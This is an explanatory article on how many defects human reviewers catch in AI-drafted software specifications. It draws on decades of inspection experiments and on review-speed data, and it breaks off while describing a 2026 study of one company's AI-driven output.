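# How much human reviewers can catch in AI-drafted specifications

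## What is an AI-drafted specification, and what is a human review of it supposed to catch?

A specification states what a system must do. For software, it is usually a document that people agree on before anyone writes the program, and it may contain ordinary sentences, diagrams or formal logic. Until recently people wrote these documents themselves, but AI coding tools now write them too. A developer types a short request, a language model expands it into pages of requirements and design, and the developer reads and approves them. An AI model then writes the program from the approved text, so any error the developer misses becomes part of the model's instructions. Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how well people find errors in specifications.

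### One rule, written three ways

A requirement describes behaviour that somebody outside the system can observe. A requirement for a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit might read: "When a withdrawal would take the customer's total for the day above £300, the system shall refuse it." This sentence follows EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a template that puts a condition after "when" and the required behaviour after "shall". Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro writes its requirements in this template, according to *Feature Specs*, a page of its documentation.

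A design decision settles how the system will do it. Here, the bank's central server might keep the running total for each account, and every machine might check with the server before it pays out. The customer never sees this, but it matters because if each machine kept its own total, a customer could collect £300 from every machine in town.

The same rule can also be a formula:

paid_today + amount > 300 → refuse

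The arrow means "implies", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. A specification written in a mathematical language like this is a formal specification, and a computer can check a program against it. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a May 2026 post by the tool's developers, describes an optional step in which a language model does this translation. The model puts the "when" part of each sentence to the left of the arrow and the "shall" part to the right.

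Now suppose the bank has decided on £300 but the draft has £500. The sentence is clear and testable, but only a reader who knows the bank's policy can see that the value is wrong.

In a contradiction, two passages each make sense alone, but no program can satisfy both. For example, page 2 might limit every customer to withdrawing £300 a day, while page 9 lets premium customers withdraw £1,000 at any time. To notice the conflict, the reviewer has to remember page 2 when reading page 9.

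Ambiguity is harder to notice, because most readers settle on one meaning without seeing the other. "The day" may mean midnight to midnight or any period of 24 hours. On the first reading, a customer can take £300 at 23:55 and another £300 ten minutes later.

The draft also has omissions, which give a reviewer no wrong text to notice. The rule does not cover a machine that debits the account and then jams before the notes come out, so it is unclear whether the failed withdrawal counts towards the limit. The formula also does not require the machine to pay when a request is under the limit, so a machine that refused every customer would comply.

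Researchers use much the same classes. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) lists omissions, ambiguous information, inconsistent information and incorrect facts. It also includes extraneous information, which nobody needs, and a miscellaneous class. It does not treat the boundaries between classes as sharp.

Kiro's developers illustrate how ordinary such defects look with a draft requirement for deleting a property from an online platform. The draft has five acceptance criteria (conditions the finished feature must meet). One criterion has the platform remove the record, while another has it keep the record in the database for audit. None covers a property that still has active leases, a property that does not exist, or an owner who cancels at the confirmation prompt. The repaired version has eight criteria. This example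 is a vendor's showcase, so it doesn't show how often such defects occur, but the developers also report that most requirements from a first conversation with the AI start out too vague to analyse for contradictions or gaps. They add that a person's first draft would be similar.

### How the tools produce a draft

Developers call this way of working spec-driven development. In Kiro, the developer starts by describing a feature in a chat window. According to Kiro's *Specs*, the tool then writes one file for the requirements, one for the technical design and one for the list of programming tasks. At each phase the developer can press a Review button, comment on specific passages and send the comments back. The developer can instead choose Quick Spec, which produces all three files with no approval gates between them. Kiro suggests this option for well-understood features where the developer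 trusts the output.

Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, runs inside coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. It has similar phases: specify, plan, break into tasks, and implement. GitHub's launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI*, says the developer's job is to verify each phase and look for "omissions or edge cases the AI missed". It also acknowledges that reading "walls of text can be tedious".

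In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gave an early account of what this reading involves. She tried Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, in September 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories (short statements of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria in total. In one story, a developer wanted a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", a requirement that is hard to dispute or test.

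For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced eight files that repeated one another and the existing code. Böckeler found them tedious, wrote that she would rather review code, and never finished the implementation. Even with these files, the coding agent mistook the research notes' descriptions of existing parts of the program for new requirements and built duplicates.

She still often writes some form of specification before handing work to an AI, and considers this valuable in many situations. She objects largely to the volume and to using a fixed workflow for problems of every size. Her objection is based on a few tasks and on tool versions now more than a year old, and she did not count the errors she found in the drafts.

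In November 2025, a developer at Scott Logic, another consultancy, used Spec Kit to rebuild one feature of a hobby app for go-kart racing. The tool produced 2,577 lines of Markdown (lightly formatted text) and 689 lines of code. The developer reported spending three and a half hours on review, including two hours on planning documents that perhaps nobody was meant to read. With the developer's usual method of short prompts, about 1,000 lines of code had taken 15 minutes to review. The new feature still failed at first launch because a variable never received its data. The specification did not cause that bug, so even the most careful review of it would not have helped.

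Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave a more favourable account on Software Engineering Radio in March 2026. AWS teams had used the method to build drivers that connect Java programs to a database, and also a larger cloud service. Brooker reads the AI's first draft for anything that is "not quite what I meant" and revises it with the AI. The drivers' specification could include properties such as "every connection attempt contains an authorization token", and the tool turns these into tests that try very many combinations of calls.

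AWS makes Kiro, so Brooker is not a neutral source, and the interview includes no count of defects. His forecast is still worth taking seriously. He expects developers to stop reading much of the generated code, as they once stopped reading compiler output, and to review the specification instead. He is also "not super optimistic" that code review prevents bugs. If he is right on both points, preventing bugs will depend heavily on whether people read specifications any better than they read code.

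### What tests and proofs leave to the reader

In the earlier example of the draft with the wrong limit, the developer approves £500 and the program follows it. A tester can run a million sequences of withdrawals and find none that exceeds £500, and a proof can show that no possible sequence does. Both results are correct, but the bank still lets each customer withdraw £200 a day more than it intended.

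Tests and proofs of this kind compare a program with its specification. Checking whether the specification matches what people wanted is a separate comparison, and what they wanted exists only in their heads. Kiro's developers acknowledge that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Software can do part of the checking. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes an automatic search for contradictions, vague phrases such as "large files", and missing edge cases, all of which it calls hard to catch in a read-through. The list doesn't include wrong values. A mistaken limit of £500 is still precise and consistent with the rest of the draft, so a tool can't detect the error by logic alone. At most, it can show the user an example of what the draft allows and ask whether they intended it.

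A human programmer who notices a gap in a specification may ask about it, but language models tend to fill it without saying so, as Yang and colleagues found in a 2025 study that Kiro cites. In that study, prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to give worse results after the model or wording changed. When an AI writes the program, the specification's reviewer may therefore be the only person with a chance to notice that a decision was needed.

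### Inspection, and how researchers score it

Software engineers have had a formal procedure for this kind of reading since 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the one in use at IBM. It has five steps:

1. The designer gives the team an overview.
2. Each member studies the documents alone.
3. The team meets, and one member paraphrases the design aloud while everyone looks for errors.
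4. The author corrects what they found.
5. The moderator confirms that every correction is in place.

Fagan recommended an inspection team of about four people, with the roles of moderator, designer, programmer and tester. They work from checklists of common errors and classify each error they find as missing, wrong or extra. The meeting is only for finding errors, not solutions. Sessions last at most two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that. If the corrections change more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

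A developer reviewing alone has none of this unless the organisation adds it. Fagan's inspectors also kept the higher-level design documents and specifications in the room and counted any deviation from them as an error. The reviewer of an AI-drafted specification may have only the developer's original request to check it against, perhaps two sentences that leave open most of what the draft specifies.

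Fagan measured an inspection by its detection rate, which is the number of errors it found divided by the number in the product beforehand. Suppose that the cash machine draft contains ten defects and a reviewer makes eight comments. Five point to different real defects, and three object to passages that are fine. The detection rate is 50 percent. The other three comments are false alarms, and somebody has to spend time on each. Both numbers are needed to judge a review, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would flag every wrong one but also raise many false alarms. That reviewer would still miss the omissions.

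The total of ten was given in this example, but in a real document nobody knows the total. Fagan reported that inspections had found 82 percent of the errors in one insurance company's program, but his total included only the errors people had found by inspection, in testing and in six months of use. Experimenters usually cannot wait six months, but they have two other ways to arrive at a total.

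One way to know how many defects a document contains is to plant them. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues gave professional developers from a NASA software laboratory several documents with seeded defects. One was a 17-page requirements document for a cash machine, seeded with 29 defects. Two people marked each review without knowing which reading technique the reviewer had used. The defect total still changed during the study, because the first run revealed inconsistencies that the experimenters had not planned. They reworded some sentences, revised the defect lists and marked the earlier reviews again.

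When Fabbri and colleagues reused the cash machine document, its list had 37 defects, eight more than the first list. A reviewer who finds ten defects would score 34 percent against the first list and 27 percent against the second. The experimental materials had gone through several versions in between, so the first team may not have overlooked all eight. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

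The alternative is to have experts search a document for the defects its author naturally left in it until they stop finding any. But experts miss things too, and each defect they miss inflates the reviewers' scores. If a document has 25 defects and the experts list 20, a reviewer who finds ten of those scores 50 percent when the true figure is 40. Someone also has to judge the reports that match nothing on the list. Fabbri and colleagues sorted these into new defects and false positives, so a sound but unexpected objection can count for or against the reviewer, depending on how it is classified.

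Experimenters have mostly planted the kinds of error that people make, but a language model may make other kinds. After the first run of their experiment, Basili and colleagues also decided that the general description at the start of each document had to be entirely correct, so that readers had some basis for judging the detailed requirements. A developer reading an AI draft cannot count on a correct description, because the model that wrote the requirements may have written the description too.

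## What share of the defects in a specification do trained reviewers find?

Published detection rates for trained reviewers range from 12 to 93 percent. The low figures come mostly from controlled experiments on requirements documents, and the high ones mostly from companies that inspected designs and code and later counted the errors they had missed. The experiments are closer to the task of approving a specification.

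### What teams of three found in two requirements documents

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three reading techniques. The reviewers were 48 computer science graduate students, more than half with at least two years of industrial experience. They heard two 75-minute lectures on requirements, notation and inspection, formed 16 teams of three, and practised on a 16-page specification for a bank of elevators.

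Each team then inspected two documents: a 24-page description of a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant, and a 31-page description of cruise control for a car. Both opened with an overview in English, but the detailed requirements were in SCR, a formal notation based on tables. The experimenters searched the documents themselves and listed 42 defects in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control document. They planted none of these defects. Some were in the originals, and others were introduced accidentally when the experimenters adapted the text to a standard format.

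Every reviewer read alone for up to two hours and wrote down the page and line of each suspected defect. The team then met for up to two hours, much as in Fagan's procedure, and kept a joint list. Only the real defects on that list counted towards the team's detection rate.

All reviewers received a list of defect types. Ad hoc reviewers, who had no set method, received nothing else. Checklist reviewers also had questions collected from several industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In a scenario team, each member followed a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

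Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. They used the same documents, defect lists and time limits. The table gives the average share of defects that teams found.

| Reading technique | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
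|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set method | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Three trained students who each read for up to two hours with no set method missed, on average, more than half of the listed defects in both documents.

The checklist, the industry standard at the time, made no measurable difference for the students, and the professionals did worse with it than with no method. Scenarios gave the best average in every column, but teams varied a good deal. The best student team found 31 of the 42 water-level defects using scenarios, while one professional team with a checklist found 3 of the 26 in the cruise-control document.

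The professionals scored below the students in all six comparisons. They chose their own working times, whereas the students had fixed two-hour slots, but none of them reported trouble keeping to the time limits. Each average for the professionals comes from only two teams, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, these results give no reason to expect professional developers to find more defects than graduate students do.

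### Why a narrower task helped

A scenario turns a checklist question into a task the reader has to carry out. The cash machine's specification, for example, doesn't cover a jam. If a checklist question is whether the document deals with every failure, a reader can answer yes after a quick look. A scenario could have the same reader list every event the machine may encounter and write what the document requires beside each one, which would leave the space beside the jam blank.

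The reviewers' individual lists fit this explanation. Porter and colleagues found that scenario readers detected more of the defects their own procedure targeted than other readers did, and no fewer of the rest, even though concentrating on one class of defect could have made them miss others. The three procedures together addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered, but the scenario teams still found more.

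Teams that used scenarios in their first inspection had to use them again in their second, because the experimenters feared that the procedure would influence any later reading. This leaves some doubt, because the scenario teams may have been more capable by chance.

Later results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection in UML Design* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reports that two further student experiments did not confirm the advantage of scenarios, possibly because the students lacked experience of the subject matter and had too much to learn at once. A meta-analysis of five experiments favoured scenarios overall, but its estimate of the effect was imprecise.

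In *Software product improvement with inspection*, Biffl and Halling (2000) found that individual reviewers using a checklist detected more defects in requirements than those using scenarios, but the scenario readers found more of the severe ones. A detection rate counts a clumsy phrase and a wrong withdrawal limit as one defect each, so a higher rate does not always mean a more useful review.

The team meetings in these experiments found very few errors, although Fagan's inspection procedure relied on them for that purpose. Student teams first noticed 3.9 percent of the defects at the meeting, but they lost another 7.2 percent that a member had found alone and that never reached the joint list. For the water-level document, that was about two defects gained and three lost. The professionals gained 5.0 percent and lost 6.7 percent. Neither group's net loss differed significantly from zero.

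Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of a correct objection, or that the reviewer could no longer reconstruct it. Only a day or two passed between reading and meeting, compared with one or two weeks in practice, so companies may lose more correct objections. A meeting can still remove false alarms, which detection rates don't measure. But if the aim is to find defects, collecting everyone's written comments works about as well as holding a meeting.

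### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer the viewpoint of someone who will later depend on the document. The tester writes test cases for each requirement, the designer sketches a design, and the user drafts a manual. As they work, they answer set questions, such as whether the requirement contains enough information to write a test, or whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result (both from the tester's list).

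In their NASA experiment with seeded defects, Basili and colleagues compared this technique with the reviewers' usual one, which was to look for types of problem found in earlier reviews. Twelve developers took part in a pilot run in 1994, and 14 others in a second run in 1995. They read general requirements documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and specialised ones for the flight dynamics software that their laboratory builds. To get team results, the experimenters combined the lists of three people and counted each defect once, but the reviewers never met as teams.

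| Run and documents | One reviewer, usual technique | One reviewer, perspective | Three reviewers, usual technique | Three reviewers, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and garage | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, flight dynamics | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, cash machine and garage | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, flight dynamics | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

For single reviewers, only the gain from 25 to 32 percent was statistically significant. In 1995, the reviewers' combined lists were significantly better on both kinds of document when they used perspectives. Everyone used the usual technique on a Monday and perspectives on the Wednesday, so practice may account for part of the gain. The combined lists also slightly overstate the reviewers' performance, because no defect could get lost in a meeting.

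Individual detection rates on the flight dynamics documents rose from about 14 percent in the first run to about 50 percent in the second, a much larger change than any effect of reading technique. Between the runs, the experimenters shortened these documents because the first group had found 27 pages too long for one sitting. They also added a practice session on a similar document and moved the reviewers from their own desks, where the telephone could interrupt them, to a classroom.

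The reviews of the cash machine and garage documents also moved to a classroom, but individual detection rates for them rose by only four to seven points. Shorter documents and practice with the material therefore probably explain most of the improvement on flight dynamics. This inference rests on small groups, with different people in each run.

The reviewers in the pilot had up to three hours for each document, and only one of them used more than two, so lack of time does not explain their low scores. They stopped because they thought they had finished, but they had missed most of the defects.

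### Why design inspections score higher

Experiments on design documents have produced higher rates. Laitenberger and colleagues gave 18 practitioners the designs of a web quiz and a shop's sales system, consisting largely of diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software. The designs were 21 and 18 pages long and contained 21 and 19 defects, some planted and some accidental. Teams of three found 43 percent of the defects with a checklist and 58 percent with perspective-based reading, excluding defects first found in the team meeting. Including the meeting, the perspective teams took 56 minutes of working time per defect, compared with 132 for the checklist teams.

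In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading for UML Design*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues had 59 third-year students at Osaka University inspect the design of either a seminar-booking system or a hospital system. Working individually, students with a checklist found 70 percent of the seeded defects on average, and students who read from a particular perspective found 69 percent. Most teams of three found a smaller share of the defects in requirements documents.

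The 69 percent is not comparable with the other rates because it seems to be a share of only the defects in the diagrams that each student saw. Students with a perspective looked at only some of the diagrams. They took about 51 minutes on average, at about ten minutes per defect, which implies that each found around five of the 15 defects seeded in the whole design, or a third. The checklist students inspected every diagram and found between 10 and 11 of the 15, so their 70 percent is a share of the defects in the whole document.

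The students had several advantages over a reviewer of requirements. A week earlier, they had drawn some of the diagrams for the same systems. They could also check the design against a written description of the requirements, which they could treat as correct. Laitenberger and colleagues likewise provided analysis documents for comparison. A person reviewing requirements seldom has a reliable text to check them against.

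The share found also depended on which defects each study counted. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues counted only their 15 seeded defects and judged that nothing else the students reported was a real defect. Laitenberger and colleagues added each new genuine defect to their list and marked all the reviews again, which lowers the score of anyone who had missed it. Porter and Votta used only defects that had arisen naturally, which may be harder to spot than seeded ones.

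This difference also applies to AI-drafted specifications. Checking an AI's design against sound requirements resembles the design experiments, so a developer could plausibly find more than half of the defects. The task is closer to reading the water-level document when the developer checks AI-written requirements against a two-sentence request. With tools such as Kiro and Spec Kit, developers review the requirements before the design, so they judge the design against requirements that may still contain defects.

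### Where the figures of 60 to 90 percent come from

Much of the literature on inspections quotes higher numbers. Laitenberger and colleagues repeat a claim that inspections can remove between 50 and 90 percent of the defects in a document, which they attribute to a 1986 paper by Fagan and a 1993 book by Tom Gilb and Dorothy Graham. Boehm and Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), state that peer reviews catch 60 percent of defects. Boehm had already given this figure in a 1987 column, and he and Basili kept it because the studies they knew of ranged from 31 to 93 percent, with a median of around 60. The figure covers every kind of review, and they give no separate one for requirements.

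Fagan's results do not show what share of defects a single review of a specification finds. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) collected the published industry data and described its background in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*. Fagan's 82 percent for the insurance company is 38 of 46 defects in a program of about 4,400 statements, written by two programmers. It combines design and code inspections, so reviewers had more than one chance to catch a mistake. His highest figure, 93 percent, comes from a program of about 6,300 lines at IBM in the United Kingdom and is measured against all the defects found over the product's life.

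Other results in the collection are lower. On a project with about 700,000 lines of code and more than 400 developers, design inspections found 54 percent of defects and code inspections found 64 percent. A project at Hewlett-Packard reported 19 percent, counting only defects that testing could also have found. In an experiment, 59 highly experienced professionals inspected a program and found 38 percent of its defects on average.

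One figure in the collection does concern specifications. An IBM laboratory reported that inspections of module and interface specifications found 88 percent of the defects. These documents describe how the parts of a program fit together, which a reviewer can often check against the neighbouring parts, whereas requirements have to match what a customer wants. Briand and colleagues also expected their data to come from companies that had some success with inspections. Companies that gave up on inspections are less likely to have published their rates.

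A larger problem with industry figures is that the total usually includes only the defects somebody found, as Fagan's did. For code, that total is a reasonable approximation, because a mistake in the code often makes a test fail. But if the specification gives the wrong withdrawal limit, tests based on it cannot expose the error. Unless a customer or the bank notices and somebody records a defect, the error is left out of the total and the inspection's detection rate is overstated. A rate of 60 or 90 percent from company records is therefore probably too optimistic for a review of requirements.

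Boehm and Basili also write that perspective-based reviews catch 35 percent more defects than undirected ones. This gain is relative, so a reviewer who would otherwise find 25 of 100 defects would find about 34. They add that the improvement varies between 15 and 50 percent.

### Which defects escape, and how much reviewers differ

There is less evidence on which defects reviewers miss most than on how many they find overall. Basili and colleagues left a full breakdown by defect type to later work, and Porter and Votta's team averages combine all types. Reviewers probably find a smaller share of omissions than of defects overall, since an omission leaves no wrong text to notice.

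Scenario readers were better at finding the defects they were looking for, and one of the three procedures targeted missing or ambiguous functions. This suggests that ordinary reading had missed some of them. Porter and Votta also compiled their lists of 42 and 26 defects by reading, so the lists exclude any omissions they overlooked. Detection rates for omissions are probably lower than even a breakdown of the published data would show.

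Laitenberger and colleagues point out that checklists are usually based on past defects, so their users may also miss whole classes of defect that nobody has detected before. If language models make mistakes that human authors seldom make, a checklist from older projects will not include them. Reviews also do poorly on some defects that are easier to find by running the program. Boehm and Basili give the examples of errors in algorithms and in concurrency, which means several things happening at once, such as two cash machines paying out from the same account.

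The share of defects found varies as much between reviewers as between documents. Porter and Votta give two teams' results as an illustration. Before they met, members of one team, which used scenarios, had found 6, 9 and 18 of the 42 defects in the water-level document. Members of the other team, which had no set method, had found 4, 6 and 7 of the 26 defects in the cruise-control document. Part of the difference within the scenario team may come from the scenarios, since each covered a different number of defects.

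Scores also vary widely within larger groups given identical instructions. Among the Osaka students with checklists, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points. If their scores were normally distributed, about two thirds of them found between 59 and 82 percent of the defects. The variances that Basili and colleagues published for 1995 correspond to a standard deviation of about 12 points on the cash machine and garage documents, and about 27 points on flight dynamics. With an average of 49 percent and a spread that wide, one professional could easily find a quarter of the defects and a colleague three quarters. Judging by the same figures, the differences were mostly not due to luck, because people who did well on one document tended to do well on the next of the same kind.

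Good reviewers are hard to identify in advance. Basili and colleagues compared reviewers' scores under perspective-based reading with their years of work as a designer, tester or user, and found no correlation above 0.35. Some less experienced developers seemed to apply the technique better; they appeared to follow it more closely, while their experienced colleagues tended to fall back on old habits. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, describes earlier signs of a similar pattern, in which less experienced inspectors needed detailed instructions to find more defects, but too much detail reduced the number that experienced inspectors found. A senior title is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will catch most of the errors in a draft. Asking candidates to review a document with known defects would be a better test.

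### A range for one reviewer and for a team

All of these reviewers had advantages over a developer who approves an AI draft between other tasks. They were trained in inspection, had time set aside for it, and had no other job than finding defects. Most of their documents had fewer than 30 pages. The developer's one advantage over them is knowing what the software is for. That knowledge helps the developer catch a wrong withdrawal limit, if they read the line, but it helps less with a contradiction between distant pages or a case they have never considered.

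None of the experiments used a document written by a language model, so their rates are only a starting point for estimating what share of defects reviewers find in AI-drafted specifications. The rates are more likely to be too high than too low for reviewers without training or time set aside for the review.

On requirements documents, the typical trained reviewer found between a fifth and a third of the known defects. The average fell to about 13 percent on long flight dynamics documents and reached about 50 percent on shorter ones after practice. Teams of three mostly averaged 25 to 60 percent, though the extremes were 15 percent for professionals using a checklist and 85 percent for combined lists on the shortened NASA documents. For a requirements document of 15 to 30 pages, it is reasonable to assume that one careful reviewer will find about 25 percent of the defects and a team of three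 about 40 percent.

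## How fast can people review, and what happens when AI drafts arrive faster?

The estimate that one careful reviewer finds about 25 percent of the defects comes from people who had time to read the whole document. Judging by their working times, most reviewers in the NASA pilot read the cash machine specification at a rate of at least eight or nine pages an hour. Porter and Votta's reviewers had to cover at least 12 to 16 pages an hour to finish within their time limit. If a reviewer gets more AI-drafted pages than they can read at these rates, and no extra time, they have to read faster or leave some pages unread.

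### What speed does to a code review

Most research on review speed concerns code. Fagan published rates for each stage of an inspection at IBM. For systems programs, such as parts of an operating system, each team member prepared at about 100 lines of design or 125 lines of code an hour. The team then met and covered 130 lines of design or 150 lines of code an hour, and could hold two two-hour meetings a day. Fagan offered these rates as starting points for a schedule and did not measure how many more errors a team would miss at a higher speed.

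Inspections at the insurance company in the same paper found 82 percent of the known errors. Its meetings covered 652 lines of design or 539 lines of code an hour, roughly four to five times the pace for systems programs. A reasonable speed evidently depends on how difficult the material is, even within software.

Reading at the slower rates takes many hours. According to *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide that lists speeds close to Fagan's, inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours. In a team of four, each person would spend about an hour on the overview, four hours preparing and four or five hours in the meeting.

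*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested whether review speed affects the share of defects found. It analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers using the Personal Software Process, in which people review their own work and record their time and defects. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Speed made a significant difference even after the analysis allowed for each developer's ability. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports similar shares in later data from courses in the same method, with 53 percent of design defects and 62 percent of code defects found.

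These developers reviewed their own work, so they already knew what every line was for, whereas someone checking an AI's draft has to work that out first. The result is good evidence that review speed matters, but the percentages are probably too high for people reviewing text they didn't write.

The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time has a weaker basis. It comes from a study at Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the review tool, analysed the data and summarised the results on CM Crossroads. Smart Bear advised reviewers to stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, when concentration drops. According to the company's longer write-up, quoted by Conley, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in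 87 percent of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour.

Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so Smart Bear judged reviews by the number of defects found per thousand lines. That measure falls as changes get longer, even if reviewers do nothing differently. A reviewer who finds four defects in a 100-line change scores 40 per thousand lines, and one who finds four in a 400-line change scores 10. The lower score could mean that the second reviewer missed a dozen defects or that the longer change had only four.

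In Smart Bear's data, reviewers found hardly any defects when authors had annotated their changes before the review. The company read 300 of these reviews and concluded that there were few defects left to find, because the authors had already noticed and fixed their mistakes while writing the notes.

The totals also imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum of 400. A few very large changes may have raised the average, but it is still oddly high for data used to support that limit. Given Kemerer and Paulk's result, the advice to read slowly is probably sound, but the exact limits deserve less trust than people usually give them.

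### Pages an hour

Two sets of industrial records include a pace for reviewing documents. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's unmanned spacecraft. About one in six inspections covered code, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test documents. JPL advised teams to review at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting, or 20 pages an hour, after everyone had read the material alone.

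The average JPL inspection covered 35 pages, involved about five people and found 17 defects. Finding each defect took 1.1 hours of staff time, so the team spent about 19 hours finding them, or a little over three and a half hours each. Each person therefore covered roughly ten pages an hour, counting both preparation and the meeting.

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, including 145 of specifications. The median specification had 24 pages, and the median specification review took seven person-hours, including the meeting. With three reviewers, the most common number, each person again covered about ten pages an hour. Specification reviews often had more than three people, and each person then went faster. Dividing one median by another is also crude, but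 the rates for the two organisations are close to each other and to those in the experiments.

These reviewers worked at ten pages an hour. Neither set of records shows what share of the defects they found, or whether they would have found many more at five pages an hour.

NASA has the best data on that question, and the results are mixed. In its inspection standard, NASA (2013) warns that detection falls "dramatically" at higher page rates. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) collected records of 2,529 inspections from five NASA centres. Among those with a recorded page rate, the 138 inspections within the recommended range found an average of 13.8 defects, and the 489 outside it found 6.5. For inspections from 1995 onwards, however, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which was not a significant difference. Only 23 of these newer inspections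 were within the range, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The NASA standard cites a 2012 analysis as evidence that speed matters on recent projects too.

Inspections within the range also took more staff time and found fewer defects per staff hour. If slower reading is why they found more defects, each additional defect took more staff time to find than the ones before.

Laitenberger and colleagues used the Lucent records to estimate how strongly document length, preparation time and defects found were related, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. For specifications, the link was only 0.17 from length to preparation time, 0.77 from preparation time to defects found, and 0.11 directly from length to defects found. Reviewers apparently spent about as many hours on a long specification as on a short one, and they tended to find more defects when they spent more hours.

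The strong link between review time and defects found may exist partly because reviewers who find many defects need time to write them down. The weak link between draft length and review time doesn't have that problem, and it implies that when a draft doubles in length, people read it almost twice as fast.

### Why a rate for code converts poorly

A JPL page had 38 lines of text, so 200 lines an hour would be about five pages an hour, half the speed at which the JPL and Lucent reviewers read. This doesn't show that they read too fast, because a line of code and a line of a specification take different amounts of work to review.

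In the designs Fagan described, one statement became three to ten instructions in the finished program. A single requirement can cover far more. The sentence about the £300 limit affects the cash machine, the central server and whatever keeps the running total. Reviewers also have more to find on each page of requirements. According to the curve Kelly and colleagues fitted to their data, inspectors found about 1.7 defects per page of requirements and 0.3 per page of code.

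A code reviewer can often check a function by reading it from top to bottom, but finding a contradiction between requirements means comparing passages that may be far apart. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of pages. Review rates measured in pages of requirements are therefore a better guide than rates converted from code, even though the page rates come from less careful studies.

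### When there are more pages than hours

Suppose four reviewers can each spend five hours a week reading specifications. At ten pages an hour, they can cover 200 pages a week if one person reads each page. If three people read every page, as in the teams that found about 40 percent of the defects, they can cover about 67 pages a week.

| New pages per week | Speed needed to read every page once | Share read at ten pages an hour |
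|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 pages an hour | 100% |
| 200 | 10 pages an hour | 100% |
| 400 | 20 pages an hour | 50% |
| 600 | 30 pages an hour | 33% |

AI tools can reach 200 pages quickly. The 2,577 lines of Markdown that Spec Kit wrote for one feature of the go-kart app would fill about 68 JPL pages, so three features of that size would take the team's whole week. The Scott Logic developer spent three and a half hours reviewing the Markdown and the code, a pace of at least 19 pages an hour. The page count is approximate because a line of Markdown can be blank or contain a whole paragraph.

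A reviewer who finds 25 percent of the defects in the pages they read, but reads only half of the pages, finds about 12 or 13 percent of the total. The effect of reading faster is uncertain, because nobody has measured how many defects reviewers find in the same requirements document at several speeds. A reviewer who skims all 400 pages might find more or fewer defects than one who reads 200 properly.

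Reviewers can also add hours. A team of four that spends 40 hours a week reading 400 pages keeps its detection rate, but each reviewer then spends more than a working day a week on it. The best field data on what reviewers do when volume rises come from code review.

### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the shared program when it is merged. The company didn't limit spending on AI coding tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

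The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to the developers' own use of the tools. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

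Developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

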